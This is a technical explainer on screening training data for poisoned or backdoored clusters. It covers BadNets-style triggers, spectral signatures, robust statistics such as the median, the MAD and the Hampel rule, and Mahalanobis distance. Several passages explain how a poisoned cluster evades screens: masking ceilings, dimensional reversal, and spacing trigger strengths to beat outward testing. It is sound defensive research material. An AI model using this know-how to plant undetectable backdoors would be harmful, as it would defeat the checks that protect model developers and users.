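# Screening training data for clusters of poisoned or backdoored examples

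## What a poisoned cluster is and what screening tries to do

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples to change what a machine-learning model does once trained. Often the attacker wants a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of a picture. The model behaves normally on every other input, so ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor. Screening tries to find the poisoned examples in the training data and remove them.

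*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, describes how outsiders can poison a dataset by leaving corrupted files on the web for data-harvesting bots to collect, or by sending them directly to whoever is assembling the dataset. In an early demonstration, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a street-sign classifier partly on images of stop signs that had a sticker on them and were labeled "speed limit". The classifier then mistook stop signs with the sticker for speed-limit signs, while its accuracy on clean images dropped by less than 1%.

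An attacker usually needs many examples with the same trigger to plant such a behaviour, and a defender can look for this repetition.

### Five hundred marked planes among five thousand birds

The running example comes from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018), which uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs, 5,000 for each of ten labels. Suppose an attacker takes 500 pictures of planes, turns one pixel near the bottom right of each picture grey, labels them all "bird" and adds them to the collection. The bird class (everything labelled "bird") now holds 5,000 clean pictures and 500 poisoned ones.

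In one run, Tran and colleagues trained a model on data with 500 mislabelled images in the bird class. It classified 92.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 92.7% for a model trained on clean data. When they added the mark to test images from the attacker's source class, the model labelled 89.8% of them as birds. This 89.8% is the attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. The clean model also labelled 1.2% of the marked images as birds through ordinary error, so the rate is not zero even without an attack.

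The contamination fraction, written ε, is the poisoned share of the group that the defender screens, whether that group is a class, a source or the whole dataset. The same attack can therefore have a different ε depending on the group. Here, the 500 poisoned images make up just under 1% of the whole dataset, which now has 50,500 images, but 9.1% of the 5,500 images in the bird class.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) gives the poisoned share of the target class after an attack as p/(q + p), where p is the amount of poison as a share of the dataset and q is the target class's share before the attack. For the birds, that is 0.01/(0.10 + 0.01), or 9.1%. With a hundred equal classes instead of ten, the same 1% of poison would make up half of the target class, and any more would outnumber the clean examples there.

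The formula applies only when the poison enters the class from outside. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters pictures already in the class and keeps their labels, so the class does not grow and its poisoned share is p/q. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a detection method, reports both the dataset-wide and the target-class rate for clean-label attacks. Published percentages can also use different denominators. Tran and colleagues call the 500-image attack "10%" because they divide by the 5,000 clean images rather than by all 5,500 images in the class.

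### Why the poison lies together

The 500 planes do not form a cluster in raw pixels, because they show different aircraft against different skies and one grey pixel barely changes the distance between any two pictures. Tran and colleagues tried their detector directly on the images and found the signal too weak.

Inside a trained model, poisoned examples differ from clean ones in their representations. A representation is the vector of internal activations that a model produces for an example, usually read from one of its later layers. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, explain the difference by how the model arrives at the label. A clean bird is labeled "bird" because of features that go with birds, while a marked plane gets the same label because of plane features plus the mark. The planes' activations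 therefore differ from the birds', and in much the same way for all 500 planes. Tran and colleagues argue that training strengthens this effect, because the mark alone strongly predicts the label and a model learning to classify tends to amplify such a signal.

Chen and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews (where the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of the text). When they used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to split the activations of a poisoned class into two clusters, the poisoned examples landed in a different cluster from the clean ones more than 99% of the time. The attacks were simple and the models small by today's standards. K-means with two clusters also splits any class in two, so the split alone doesn't show that a class is poisoned.

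Researchers still use this premise. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) splits each class in two and treats the more compact group as suspicious, on the assumption that clean examples are more varied. For text, *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) relies on a clustering detector because poisoned samples "tend to form compact minority clusters", though it does not separately measure how many of them the detector catches. These papers are evidence that researchers find the premise useful, but weaker evidence that it holds for any given attack.

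Poisoned and clean examples do not always separate clearly. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 can leave their representations poorly separated for a clustering method, although Tran and colleagues had removed single-pixel poison from the same dataset using a different score. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *FLARE*, found that the layer where the two groups separate varies with the type of attack, so a defender who examines only the last layer may miss the separation.

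A cluster also does a different kind of damage from scattered errors. Let Δ stand for the distance between the mean of the poisoned cluster and the mean of the clean data, in clean standard deviations. Mixing the cluster into the group moves the group's mean by ε × Δ towards the poison. In the bird class, a cluster at Δ = 5 would move the mean by about 0.45 standard deviations. Now suppose that the 500 bad examples were honest labelling mistakes, each displaced just as far but in its own direction. Their pulls would largely cancel, and the mean would hardly move. Scattered mistakes also tend to be isolated, which makes them easy to spot one at a time, whereas every marked plane has 499 others for company. (The shared trigger means that the poisoned examples are not independent of one another, which undermines some standard guarantees as well.)

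### What three identical outliers do to a list of numbers

Most screens reduce each example to a score and flag the unusual scores. Deciding which scores are unusual requires a measure of their centre and a measure of their spread, and two pairs of measures are common.

The mean is the sum of the values divided by their number. The standard deviation measures spread around the mean. To compute it, one squares each value's distance from the mean, adds up the squares, divides by one less than the number of values, and takes the square root. The median is the middle value when the values are sorted, or the average of the two middle values if there is an even number of them. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median distance of the values from their median, multiplied by 1.4826. The multiplier makes the MAD match the standard deviation when the data follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

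Take ten clean scores: 41, 44, 46, 48, 49, 51, 52, 54, 56 and 59. Then add three poisoned examples that all score 90.

| Statistic | Ten clean scores | With three scores of 90 added |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50.0 | 59.2 |
| Standard deviation | 5.5 | 18.2 |
| Median | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| MAD | 5.9 | 8.9 |

The mean now lies above all ten clean scores, and the standard deviation has more than tripled. The median has moved by two points and the MAD by three.

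The usual test for an outlier is the z-score, a value's distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) uses 2.5 as a typical cutoff. The three 90s fall below it, with z-scores of only 1.7, because they pull the mean towards themselves and inflate the standard deviation. This effect is called masking, where outliers go undetected because they distort the estimates used to judge them. The robust z-score uses the median and the MAD instead. It gives each 90 a value of 4.3, well over the cutoff, while no clean score gets a value above 1.3.

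Masking also occurs in longer lists. NIST's *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test*, a manual page from the US standards institute, works through 54 numbers with three high values. A test for a single outlier measures how many standard deviations the most extreme value is from the mean of the full list. The result is 3.12, below the 3.16 required at the 5% level, so the test finds no outliers. After the two highest values are removed, the third gives 3.18, above the required 3.14, and the full procedure counts all three as outliers.

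The opposite error is swamping, where clean examples get flagged because outliers have distorted the estimates. Suppose a defender flags every score more than 15 points from the mean. With only the ten clean scores, this rule flags nothing. After the three poisoned scores of 90 are added, it flags all three, but it also flags the clean scores 41 and 44 because the poison has raised the mean.

Two rates measure such errors. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples that the screen flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags. On the thirteen scores, the ordinary z-score rule has a true positive rate of 0% and a false positive rate of 0%. The robust rule has rates of 100% and 0%, and the 15-point rule has rates of 100% and 20%.

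A screen with a low false positive rate can still discard many clean examples, because they far outnumber the poisoned ones. Yang and colleagues report average true positive rates above 99.5% and false positive rates below 2% on each of three image datasets. A screen that flagged 2% of the 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 images would discard 1,000 of them to catch 500 marked planes. If the defender could apply the same screen only to the bird class, it would discard 100 clean images.

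The breakdown point of a statistic is the smallest share of bad data that can make its estimate arbitrarily wrong. A single extreme value can make the mean or standard deviation arbitrarily large, so their breakdown point is 0% in large samples. For the median and the MAD it is about 50%, which Rousseeuw and Hubert note is the best possible, since the clean data have to be in the majority. That limit matters in datasets with many small classes, where 1% of poison overall can fill half a class, as the arithmetic above shows. Even a share of bad data well below the breakdown point can make an estimate badly wrong.

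### The steps of a screen

Published methods differ a good deal in their details, but most follow roughly this order.

1. Extract features. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, backdoor and all, and records a representation of every training example. This sounds perverse, but the model has to learn the trigger before its activations can give the trigger away. Chen and colleagues read the last hidden layer, while Hou and colleagues gather unusual activations from all of them.

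2. Choose groups. Screening class by class is the common choice, because it raises ε from 1% to 9.1% in the running example and removes the large differences between birds, ships and frogs. Grouping by source makes sense if one contributor may have supplied all the poison.

3. Score the examples. Tran and colleagues score each one by how far it lies from the class mean along the direction in which the class varies most. Yang and colleagues use a clean reference set, a small set of examples known to be unpoisoned (30 per class by default). They rebuild each representation as a blend of clean ones from the same class and look at what the blend fails to explain. A large remainder does not count as suspicious by itself, since an unusual but honest bird will also leave one; they look for a remainder that many examples share.

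4. Set a cutoff. It can come from a guess at the amount of poison or from the scores of the clean reference set.

5. Remove what lies beyond it. Tran and colleagues remove one and a half times the assumed number of poisoned examples, which for the bird class means 750 pictures if the defender assumes 500. In the run described above, 7 poisoned pictures stayed behind. So the screen caught 493 of 500, a true positive rate of 98.6%, and took about 257 clean pictures with them, a false positive rate of 5.1%.

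6. Retrain from scratch on what remains. In the same run the attack success rate fell from 89.8% to 1.5%, close to the 1.2% of the clean model, and accuracy on ordinary images held at 92.7%.

7. Check the result. Researchers can measure the attack success rate because they planted the trigger themselves. A real defender does not know the trigger and has to examine the removed examples instead. Chen and colleagues suggest averaging the images in a suspicious cluster and looking at the result, or training a new model without the cluster and asking it to classify the removed pictures. If it calls most of them birds, the screen has probably thrown out good data. If it calls them planes, the defender has found the attack and also learned which class the attacker started from.

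## Scoring one number per example: mean and standard deviation against median and MAD

In the earlier list of thirteen scores, the three poisoned values of 90 had z-scores of only 1.7. If all three had been 9,000, their z-scores would have been 1.75. The z-score of a tight cluster has a ceiling that depends on the cluster's share of the group, however far out the cluster is. The robust z-score, which uses the median and the MAD, has no such ceiling while the poison is a minority, but it weakens as the poison's share grows, and sooner than its 50% breakdown point suggests.

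### Why distance cannot rescue the z-score

Suppose the scores are scaled so that the clean examples have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a cluster containing a fraction ε of all examples is centred Δ above the clean mean. The mean of all the scores is then εΔ, so the cluster's centre is (1 − ε)Δ above it.

The variance of the mixture has two parts. One is the spread within each group, which is 1 if the cluster is as spread out as the clean data. The other comes from the gap between the groups. The clean scores (share 1 − ε) have their centre εΔ away from the overall mean, and the poisoned scores (share ε) have theirs (1 − ε)Δ away. Squaring those distances, weighting them by the shares and adding them gives ε(1 − ε)Δ². The z-score of the cluster's centre is therefore

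z = (1 − ε)Δ / √(1 + ε(1 − ε)Δ²)

With ε = 10% and Δ = 10, the mean moves to 1, the standard deviation grows to 3.16, and z is 9/3.16, or 2.85. (If the poisoned scores were all identical, the 1 under the root would become 1 − ε, and z would be 2.86.)

As Δ grows, the 1 under the root stops mattering, and z rises towards √((1 − ε)/ε) without reaching it. At ε = 10% that limit is exactly 3, so a cutoff of 3 misses a tight cluster at any distance once it makes up 10% of the group. More generally, z cannot reach a cutoff of c once ε is at least 1/(1 + c²). Raising the cutoff to spare clean examples lowers this threshold, from 13.8% at a cutoff of 2.5 to 7.5% at 3.5, so the screen also misses smaller clusters at any distance.

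The 500 marked planes make up 9.1% of the bird class, which puts the ceiling at 3.16. A cutoff of 3 catches them only if Δ exceeds 10.4, and a cutoff of 3.5 never catches them. The ceiling is this low because the screening is done class by class. Across the whole dataset, the planes are just under 1% and the ceiling is about 10, but the differences between birds, ships and frogs increase the clean spread and shrink Δ.

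Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, found the ceiling in usage data for about 600,000 disk drives in backup servers. The drives were in groups of 14, and no disk's z-score within its group exceeded 3.474. They showed that this limit was arithmetic, although the team that supplied the data had attributed it to a physical constraint. If k of n values are outliers at the same point, no z-score can exceed √((n − 1)(n − k)/(nk)), which is 3.474 for one outlier among 14 and 2.36 for two. A cutoff of 3 can therefore catch one heavily used disk but miss two with the same usage.

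They state the bound for any k outliers, but their proof assumes the outliers are all equal, and unequal outliers can exceed it. An example in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) happens to show this. Eight of its ten numbers lie between 2.1 and 2.6, and the other two are 8.2 and 8.3. Those two have z-scores of 1.87 and 1.91, and the second exceeds the bound of 1.90 for two outliers in ten. The average z-score of any k values never exceeds the bound, so the bound still applies to a cluster as a whole. With the median and the MAD, the same two numbers score 25.9 and 26.3.

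Chamness and Traylor also point out that the masking effect of a fixed number of outliers disappears as the sample grows. (They say five outliers can reach a z-score of 4 once there are 55 values, but their formula gives 86.) This helps only if the number of poisoned examples stays fixed as the dataset grows. If their share of the dataset stays fixed instead, so does the highest z-score they can reach, however large the dataset.

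### The median and MAD under the same cluster

We now assume that the clean scores in the same mixture are normally distributed, and we write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

Half of the scores lie below the median, m. The cluster is above m, so every score below m is clean, and (1 − ε)Φ(m) = 1/2. At ε = 10%, the median is above 55.6% of the clean scores instead of 50%, which puts it at 0.14.

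The unscaled MAD, d, is the distance that makes the interval from m − d to m + d hold half of all the scores. If the cluster lies outside that interval, this half is also entirely clean, so

(1 − ε)[Φ(m + d) − Φ(m − d)] = 1/2

At ε = 10% this gives d = 0.772, and multiplying by 1.4826 gives a scaled MAD of 1.145. A cluster at Δ = 10 therefore has a robust z-score of (10 − 0.14)/1.145 ≈ 8.6, compared with 2.85 using the mean and standard deviation.

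Neither equation contains Δ, so once the cluster is beyond m + d, moving it further away changes neither the median nor the MAD, and its score rises linearly with distance. A cluster closer than m + d scores below 0.6745, the reciprocal of 1.4826, and no sensible cutoff would catch it.

The table compares the two rules at a common cutoff of 3.

| ε | z-score at Δ = 10 | Ceiling on the z-score | Δ needed to reach a z-score of 3 | Robust z-score at Δ = 10 | Δ needed to reach a robust z-score of 3 |
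|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.02 | 9.95 | 3.2 | 9.9 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 3.96 | 4.36 | 4.4 | 9.3 | 3.3 |
| 9.1% (bird class) | 2.99 | 3.16 | 10.4 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 2.85 | 3.00 | never | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 1.94 | 2.00 | never | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 1.49 | 1.53 | never | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| 40% | 1.20 | 1.22 | never | 3.1 | 9.6 |
| 45% | 1.08 | 1.11 | never | 2.2 | 13.2 |

When 1% of the examples are poisoned, the two rules perform about equally well. The difference matters most from about 5% to 30%. The z-score is already weakened at the low end of that range and useless by the high end, while the robust score still catches clusters at moderate distances.

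Beyond that, the MAD rule weakens too. At ε = 40%, the interval that defines the MAD must still hold half of all the scores. These all come from the 60% that are clean, so the interval covers 83% of the clean data and extends far into the tails. The median has drifted to 0.97 and the scaled MAD has grown to 2.88, so the rule flags the cluster only once it is 9.6 clean standard deviations away. The distance needed grows without limit as ε approaches 50%, and a screen built on the MAD is close to useless some way before that point.

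These distances are for the cluster's centre. If the poisoned scores are as spread out as the clean ones, about half of them still fall below the cutoff when the centre reaches it. The centre has to be about two standard deviations beyond the cutoff for the screen to catch 98% of the poisoned examples.

### Whether the cluster can get clean examples flagged

The earlier swamping example used a fixed margin of 15 points around the mean. With a z-score cutoff, the margin scales with the standard deviation instead.

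A cluster on the high side raises the mean, which moves the lower limit toward the lowest clean scores. It also inflates the standard deviation, which moves the limit away again, and this second effect is nearly always larger. At ε = 10% and Δ = 10, the lower limit for a cutoff of 3 is −8.5, and almost no clean scores fall below it. For any minority cluster at any distance, the limit stays at least 2.83 standard deviations from the clean mean, and it gets near that only when Δ is below 1 and the poison barely forms a separate cluster. Even then, 0.23% of clean scores fall below the limit, compared with 0.13% without poison. The MAD rule also widens its limits under a minority cluster. So in one dimension, a minority cluster makes itself harder to flag without causing clean data to be flagged in its place.

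Simulations also support this. *Multiple outlier detection tests for parametric models* (2019) compared several outlier tests and found very little swamping in any of them. The paper's proposed method wrongly flagged an average of 0.25 of 995 clean values, and 0.05 of 900 when there were more outliers. The tests differed in how many real outliers they missed.

When poisoned examples are the majority of a class, the median and MAD can flag the clean examples instead. In a dataset with 100 equal classes, an attacker who adds poison worth 1.5% of the dataset fills 60% of the target class. The median then lies among the poisoned scores, and the 40% row of the table applies to the clean examples. At Δ = 10 their centre has a robust score of 3.1 in absolute value, so the rule removes more than half of them and keeps the poison. The mean and standard deviation flag neither group, since the clean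 centre cannot score more than 1.22 either. The robust rule therefore does more harm here if the defender deletes everything it flags. The failure can at least be noticed, because a screen that flags a third of a class should prompt someone to look at the pictures.

### A MAD of zero, skewed scores and clusters inside the cutoff

If more than half of the scores are identical, the median equals that common value and the MAD is zero, so the robust z-score divides by zero. Some software then returns an error, and some treats every score that differs from the median as infinitely extreme. This can easily happen with scores that count something rare, such as unusual characters in a sentence, and with the activations of single neurons, because many networks set negative activations to zero. It also happens when a majority of the scores are identical and poisoned, in which case every clean example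 gets flagged. Using the mean absolute deviation instead avoids the division by zero, but one extreme value can make that measure arbitrarily large, so masking becomes a problem again.

The factor 1.4826 and the usual cutoffs also assume that clean scores are normally distributed, and many natural scores, such as squared distances, are far from normal. If the underlying scores are normal, a robust cutoff of 3 flags 0.27% of clean examples. If those scores are squared first, the same cutoff flags about 13%, or roughly 640 of the 5,000 clean birds. The mean and standard deviation do better here, flagging about 2%, because the long tail of the squared scores inflates the standard deviation. The MAD is insensitive to extreme values, which protects it from a poisoned cluster but also means it doesn't account for a long tail of clean scores. Taking the square root first solves the problem in this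 case. For skewed scores in general, statisticians sometimes adjust the limits with the medcouple, a robust measure of skewness, but it breaks down at 25% contamination.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin list a wrongly assumed distribution among the common sources of apparent outliers, and outlier rules can disagree widely when this happens. In *Identification of outliers in exponential samples with stepwise procedures*, Schultze and Pawlitschko applied eight procedures to 15 measurements of how long an insulating fluid withstood a high voltage, assuming that such times follow an exponential distribution. Four procedures found no outliers, and the other four found one, five, six and seven. The procedure that found seven, the most it allowed, was based on the median. Schultze and Pawlitschko took the results as a sign that the exponential assumption was doubtful, and thought a different distribution would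 suit the data better. A defender who sees a robust rule flag a large part of a class has to consider whether the assumed distribution is wrong before concluding that the class is poisoned.

Some clusters aren't far enough out for a cutoff to catch. Suppose the 500 planes all score close to 2. Their robust z-score is about 1.7, and any cutoff low enough to remove them would also remove clean birds. The scores still contain evidence of the cluster, because too many of them fall in one place. A clean class of 5,000 should have about 54 scores between 1.9 and 2.1, and this one has about 550. A cutoff ignores that excess, but methods that look for groups, covered later, can use it.

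### Removing outliers one at a time

An obvious remedy for masking is to remove the most extreme score, recompute the mean and standard deviation, and test again. Statisticians call this inward testing, and Schultze and Pawlitschko trace it to Pearson and Chandra Sekar in 1936. The procedure stops at the first score that passes the test, which can be the first score tested if the outliers form a tight cluster.

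With a cutoff of 2.5 on the same thirteen scores, the procedure stops without removing any of the three outliers, because the most extreme value, a 90, has a z-score of only 1.7. Removing one outlier would have raised the z-scores of the other two to 2.0, and removing two would have raised the z-score of the last to 2.8, which is over the cutoff.

The obstacle is much bigger in the bird class. A test with a 5% chance of any false alarm on 5,500 normal scores needs a cutoff of about 4.4, because the largest of so many clean scores is usually well above 3. A tight cluster cannot reach 4.4 once its share passes 5%, so the first round would not remove the 500 planes, which make up 9.1% of the class, however far their scores are from the rest. Schultze and Pawlitschko proved a version of this for exponential data. They showed that, with tests based on the mean, outliers do the most damage when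 they all sit at a single point, and the share of outliers needed to defeat the procedure falls towards zero as the sample grows.

Outward testing works in the opposite direction. The defender sets aside the most extreme scores, up to some maximum number, and computes the mean and standard deviation of the rest. The defender then puts back the least extreme of the scores set aside and tests it. If it passes, it stays, and the defender puts back and tests the next one. When one fails, the procedure flags it and all the scores still set aside. With the three 90s set aside, the first one put back has a z-score of 2.8, so the procedure flags all three. The NIST example of 54 numbers worked for the same reason.

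Older tests such as Grubbs and Tietjen–Moore require the exact number of outliers, as NIST notes, and a wrong number can distort their conclusions. The generalized test needs only an upper limit, but if there are more outliers than the limit, it will miss the excess. *Multiple outlier detection tests for parametric models* suggests that setting the limit high does little harm. With a limit of 40% of the sample, the test missed about as few outliers as with limits of 5 or 15 when the sample contained few outliers, and clearly fewer when it contained many.

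Davies and Gather (1993), in *The identification of multiple outliers*, compared the worst-case behavior of such procedures. They define an outlier as a value in a region where values are rare under the model for the good data, regardless of its source. A poisoned example that scores in the middle of the clean examples is therefore not an outlier. They also compare masking breakdown points, meaning the share of badly placed outliers needed to hide an arbitrarily large one. Outward testing and methods based on robust statistics both reach the highest possible value. Outward testing therefore avoids the failure that stops inward testing at the start, even when it uses the ordinary mean and standard deviation.

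Davies and Gather found, however, that robust methods do better in the worst case below the breakdown point. A tight cluster is the worst case for inward testing, but the worst case for outward testing is a series of increasingly extreme outliers, each just close enough to pass its test when it goes back in. Each outlier that passes inflates the standard deviation a little, so the next one can lie farther out. In the bird class, with a cutoff of 4.4, 500 poisoned scores spaced this way could reach about 11 clean standard deviations without being flagged. The MAD rule with the same cutoff flags everything beyond about 5.1, wherever the other outliers lie. An attacker who uses one fixed trigger is more likely to produce a cluster than a spaced series, so the MAD rule's advantage matters mainly against someone who knows the screen and can vary the strength of the trigger.

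*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) argues that inward testing needs less computation than outward testing and loses no power to a correction for multiple tests. Schultze and Pawlitschko also found that inward testing works once the median replaces the mean in each test. In their simulations, the median-based version caught the most outliers of the inward procedures, and with few outliers it beat the outward ones as well. With many outliers, however, inward procedures sometimes classified fewer than 85% of the clean values correctly, while the outward ones nearly always classified at least 90% correctly. They attribute this to cutoffs that assume no outliers are present, which are too loose in later rounds. The simulations used samples of 20 and 50 exponential values, so the percentages won't carry over to a class of 5,500 pictures.

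### The Hampel rule and the 3.5 cutoff

The Hampel rule, a robust method that Davies and Gather worked out in detail, follows a suggestion by the statistician Frank Hampel. It flags a value if its distance from the median is more than c times the scaled MAD, which is the same as applying a cutoff of c to the robust z-score. The rule scores every example once and doesn't require guessing the number of outliers.

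The choice of c depends on the number of examples. If the defender wants at most a probability α of flagging anything in N clean scores, each score can have at most a probability 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N) of being flagged. With α = 5% and 5,500 normally distributed scores, c is 4.4, the value used above. In signal processing, engineers apply the same rule within a sliding window and replace a flagged value with the window's median. For training data, defenders apply it to the examples in a class or source, or to the classes themselves, with one score per class.

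The rule can still miss many outliers despite its good worst case. In the simulations of *Multiple outlier detection tests for parametric models*, the Davies–Gather method missed the most outliers of any method tested on samples of 50, and it did especially badly when many outliers lay just beyond the edge of the outlier region. The comparison favoured the paper's own method, so it should be read with some caution, but the weakness is expected from the table above. A cluster raises the MAD and therefore the limit, so poison that would barely exceed the limit in clean data falls below it.

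The common default cutoff of 3.5 comes from Iglewicz and Hoaglin, who write the same robust z-score as 0.6745 times the distance from the median, divided by the unscaled MAD. To choose a cutoff, they simulated 10,000 normal samples at each of several sizes. For samples of 10, 20 and 40, the cutoffs were 3.41, 3.26 and 3.22 for a 10% false-alarm rate and 4.19, 3.78 and 3.60 for a 5% rate, so 3.5 lies between the two at each of these sizes. They describe these rates as shares of observations, but a tenth of all normal values lie more than 1.64 standard deviations from the mean, so the figures only make sense as shares of *samples* with at least one false flag.

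So 3.5 is a compromise for small, clean, normal samples, and Iglewicz and Hoaglin meant it for labelling values to inspect further. Its derivation involves neither clusters nor classes of several thousand examples, but it is still a reasonable choice for the bird class. On 5,000 clean normal scores it flags two or three, which is a trivial loss. With the 500 planes present, it flags the centre of their cluster once Δ reaches 4.1, while the stricter cutoff of 4.4 does so only once Δ reaches 5.1. If the clean scores are not normal, these figures don't hold, and the defender has to calibrate the cutoff on data known to be clean.

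## Measuring distance in many dimensions: how a cluster hides

The rules so far work on one score per example, but a representation has tens or hundreds of features. A cluster can be well separated from the clean data even when that separation is spread thinly over many features. Extending the rules to flag an example whenever its robust z-score on any single feature exceeds the cutoff can miss such a cluster.

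Suppose there are 64 independent features, each with a clean standard deviation of 1, and a cluster lies 10 standard deviations away, equally far out in every feature. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance in each feature is only 10/√64 = 1.25. If the cluster makes up 9.1% of its class, as the 500 marked planes do, its centre has a robust z-score of about 1.1 in every feature. A screen with a cutoff of 3.5 flags none of the poisoned examples if they are nearly identical. If they vary as much as clean examples do, it flags about 31% of them, mostly by chance, along with 1.5% of the clean ones. The sum of the 64 features, divided by 8, also has a clean standard deviation of 1, but on that score the cluster is 10 away and has a robust z-score of 8.7. However, the defender doesn't know in advance which combination of features to look at.

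In *Identification of Multivariate Outliers*, Filzmoser (2005) simulated outliers shifted by 1.5 standard deviations in every feature. With two features, more than half of the outliers fell inside the region that holds 97.5% of clean data, but with 30 features hardly any did. More features should therefore make such outliers easier to identify in principle, but Filzmoser notes that the computation gets harder.

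### Mahalanobis distance and the 1/(p + 1) threshold

Real features are also correlated, which affects what counts as unusual. Suppose two features have standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. An example at (1.5, 1.5) is ordinary, while one at (1.5, −1.5) goes against the pattern, although both are equally far from the centre. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. For an example x it is the square root of

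d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. It gives 1.5 for the ordinary example and 6.7 for the other. It is the same as whitening the data (rescaling them so that every direction has variance 1) and then measuring ordinary distance, and with a single feature it reduces to the size of the z-score. For normal data with p features, d² averages p and follows a chi-squared distribution, so defenders often flag everything above that distribution's 97.5% point. From here on, Δ is the Mahalanobis distance between the clean and poisoned means, measured with the clean covariance.

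The defender doesn't know the clean mean and covariance. The natural substitutes are the mean and covariance of all the data, poison included, and Rocke and Woodruff (1996), in *Identification of Outliers in Multivariate Data*, worked out what happens then. Let the clean data have mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, and let a fraction ε of the examples have mean μ₀ + δ and covariance Ω. The mixture has

mean = μ₀ + εδ

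covariance = (1 − ε)Σ₀ + εΩ + ε(1 − ε)δδᵀ

The last term is the many-dimensional version of the ε(1 − ε)Δ² that inflated the variance in the previous section.

Now suppose the cluster is a single point, so that Ω is zero. If we whiten the data with the clean covariance and rotate the axes so that the cluster lies on the first one, at distance Δ, the variance of the mixture is (1 − ε)(1 + εΔ²) along the first axis and 1 − ε along each of the others.

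A poisoned example is (1 − ε)Δ from the mixture's mean along the first axis and at the mean on every other axis. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is (1 − ε)Δ²/(1 + εΔ²), which rises towards (1 − ε)/ε as Δ grows. This limit is the square of the upper bound on the z-score, so extra features don't help the defender.

For a clean example, the first axis contributes ε/(1 − ε) once Δ is large. Each of the other p − 1 axes contributes 1/(1 − ε) on average. This is more than 1 because a point cluster has no spread, so including it makes the data look narrower along those axes than the clean examples are. The average total is therefore (p − 1 + ε)/(1 − ε).

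The two limits are equal when ε = 1/(p + 1). Above that share, a distant point-like cluster looks more central than the average clean example.

With p = 9 and ε = 20%, for example, the poison's squared distance from the estimated centre is 4, while clean examples average 10.25. About 93% of the clean examples are farther from the centre than the poison. The usual 97.5% cutoff flags none of the poison and about 6% of the clean examples, instead of the expected 2.5%. Deleting the most distant fifth of the data removes only clean examples.

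Masking and swamping happen together here because the average squared distance over the whole sample, measured with the sample's own mean and covariance, always equals p. If the poison falls below that average, the clean examples must average above it. In the example, where p is 9, the poisoned 20% average 4 and the clean 80% average 10.25. In one dimension, by contrast, a minority cluster escaped detection with almost no harm to clean data.

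Practical screens can easily use enough features to cause this reversal. In the bird class, ε is 1/11, so with more than 10 features, a distant point-like cluster has a smaller measured distance from the center than the average clean bird. With 64 features and Δ = 10, the planes would have a squared distance of 9, while clean birds would average 69. Across the whole dataset, ε is 1/101, so the reversal needs more than 100 features, and many models' hidden layers have that many. No cutoff can fix this, however robustly the defender chooses it, because the distances already rank the examples in the wrong order.

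### How the cluster's shape and tightness matter

Real poisoned examples differ from one another, so their cluster has some spread. Rocke and Woodruff extended the calculation to a normally distributed cluster whose covariance is λ times that of the clean data. Setting λ = 0 gives the point cluster, and λ = 1 gives a cluster with the same spread as the clean data, which they call a shift outlier. The table gives the average squared distances for a distant cluster.

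| Cluster variance relative to clean (λ) | Poison, p = 9, ε = 20% | Clean, p = 9, ε = 20% | Poison, p = 64, bird class | Clean, p = 64, bird class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 10.3 | 10 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 43 | 66 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 8.3 | 73 | 63 |

When poisoned and clean examples have equal spread, the poisoned ones are always farther from the center on average, but not by much. In the bird class, the gap in average squared distance is 10, while the squared distances of clean examples have a standard deviation of about 11, so the two groups overlap heavily. As features are added, the gap shrinks towards zero relative to that standard deviation.

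The value of λ at which the two averages are equal is

λ₀ = (1 − ε)(εp − 1 + ε) / (ε((1 − ε)p − ε))

This is 0.57 for nine features and 20% poison. It is 0.85 for the bird class with 64 features, so the planes need only be slightly less varied than the birds to look more central.

A cluster's shape also affects how hard it is to detect, even when the defender knows the true clean mean and covariance. After whitening, the average squared distance of a poisoned example from the clean mean is Δ² plus the sum of the cluster's variances along each axis. Rocke and Woodruff show that, for a cluster of fixed size, meaning a fixed product of those variances, the sum is smallest when the variances are all equal. The hardest cluster to detect at a given size therefore has the same shape as the clean data, and a smaller cluster of that shape is even harder to detect. With 64 features, a point cluster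 at Δ = 10 has a squared distance of 100, which is over the usual cutoff of 88, but one at Δ = 9 has a squared distance of 81 and passes.

Their simulations also show that a single cluster is much harder to find than scattered outliers. They tested their own search method on 400 points in 20 dimensions. Outliers made up 35% of the points and were all equally far from the centre. In a model fitted to the results, the chance of success was 4% for a single cluster, 70% for two, and 99% for four. When every outlier lay in its own direction, the method always succeeded.

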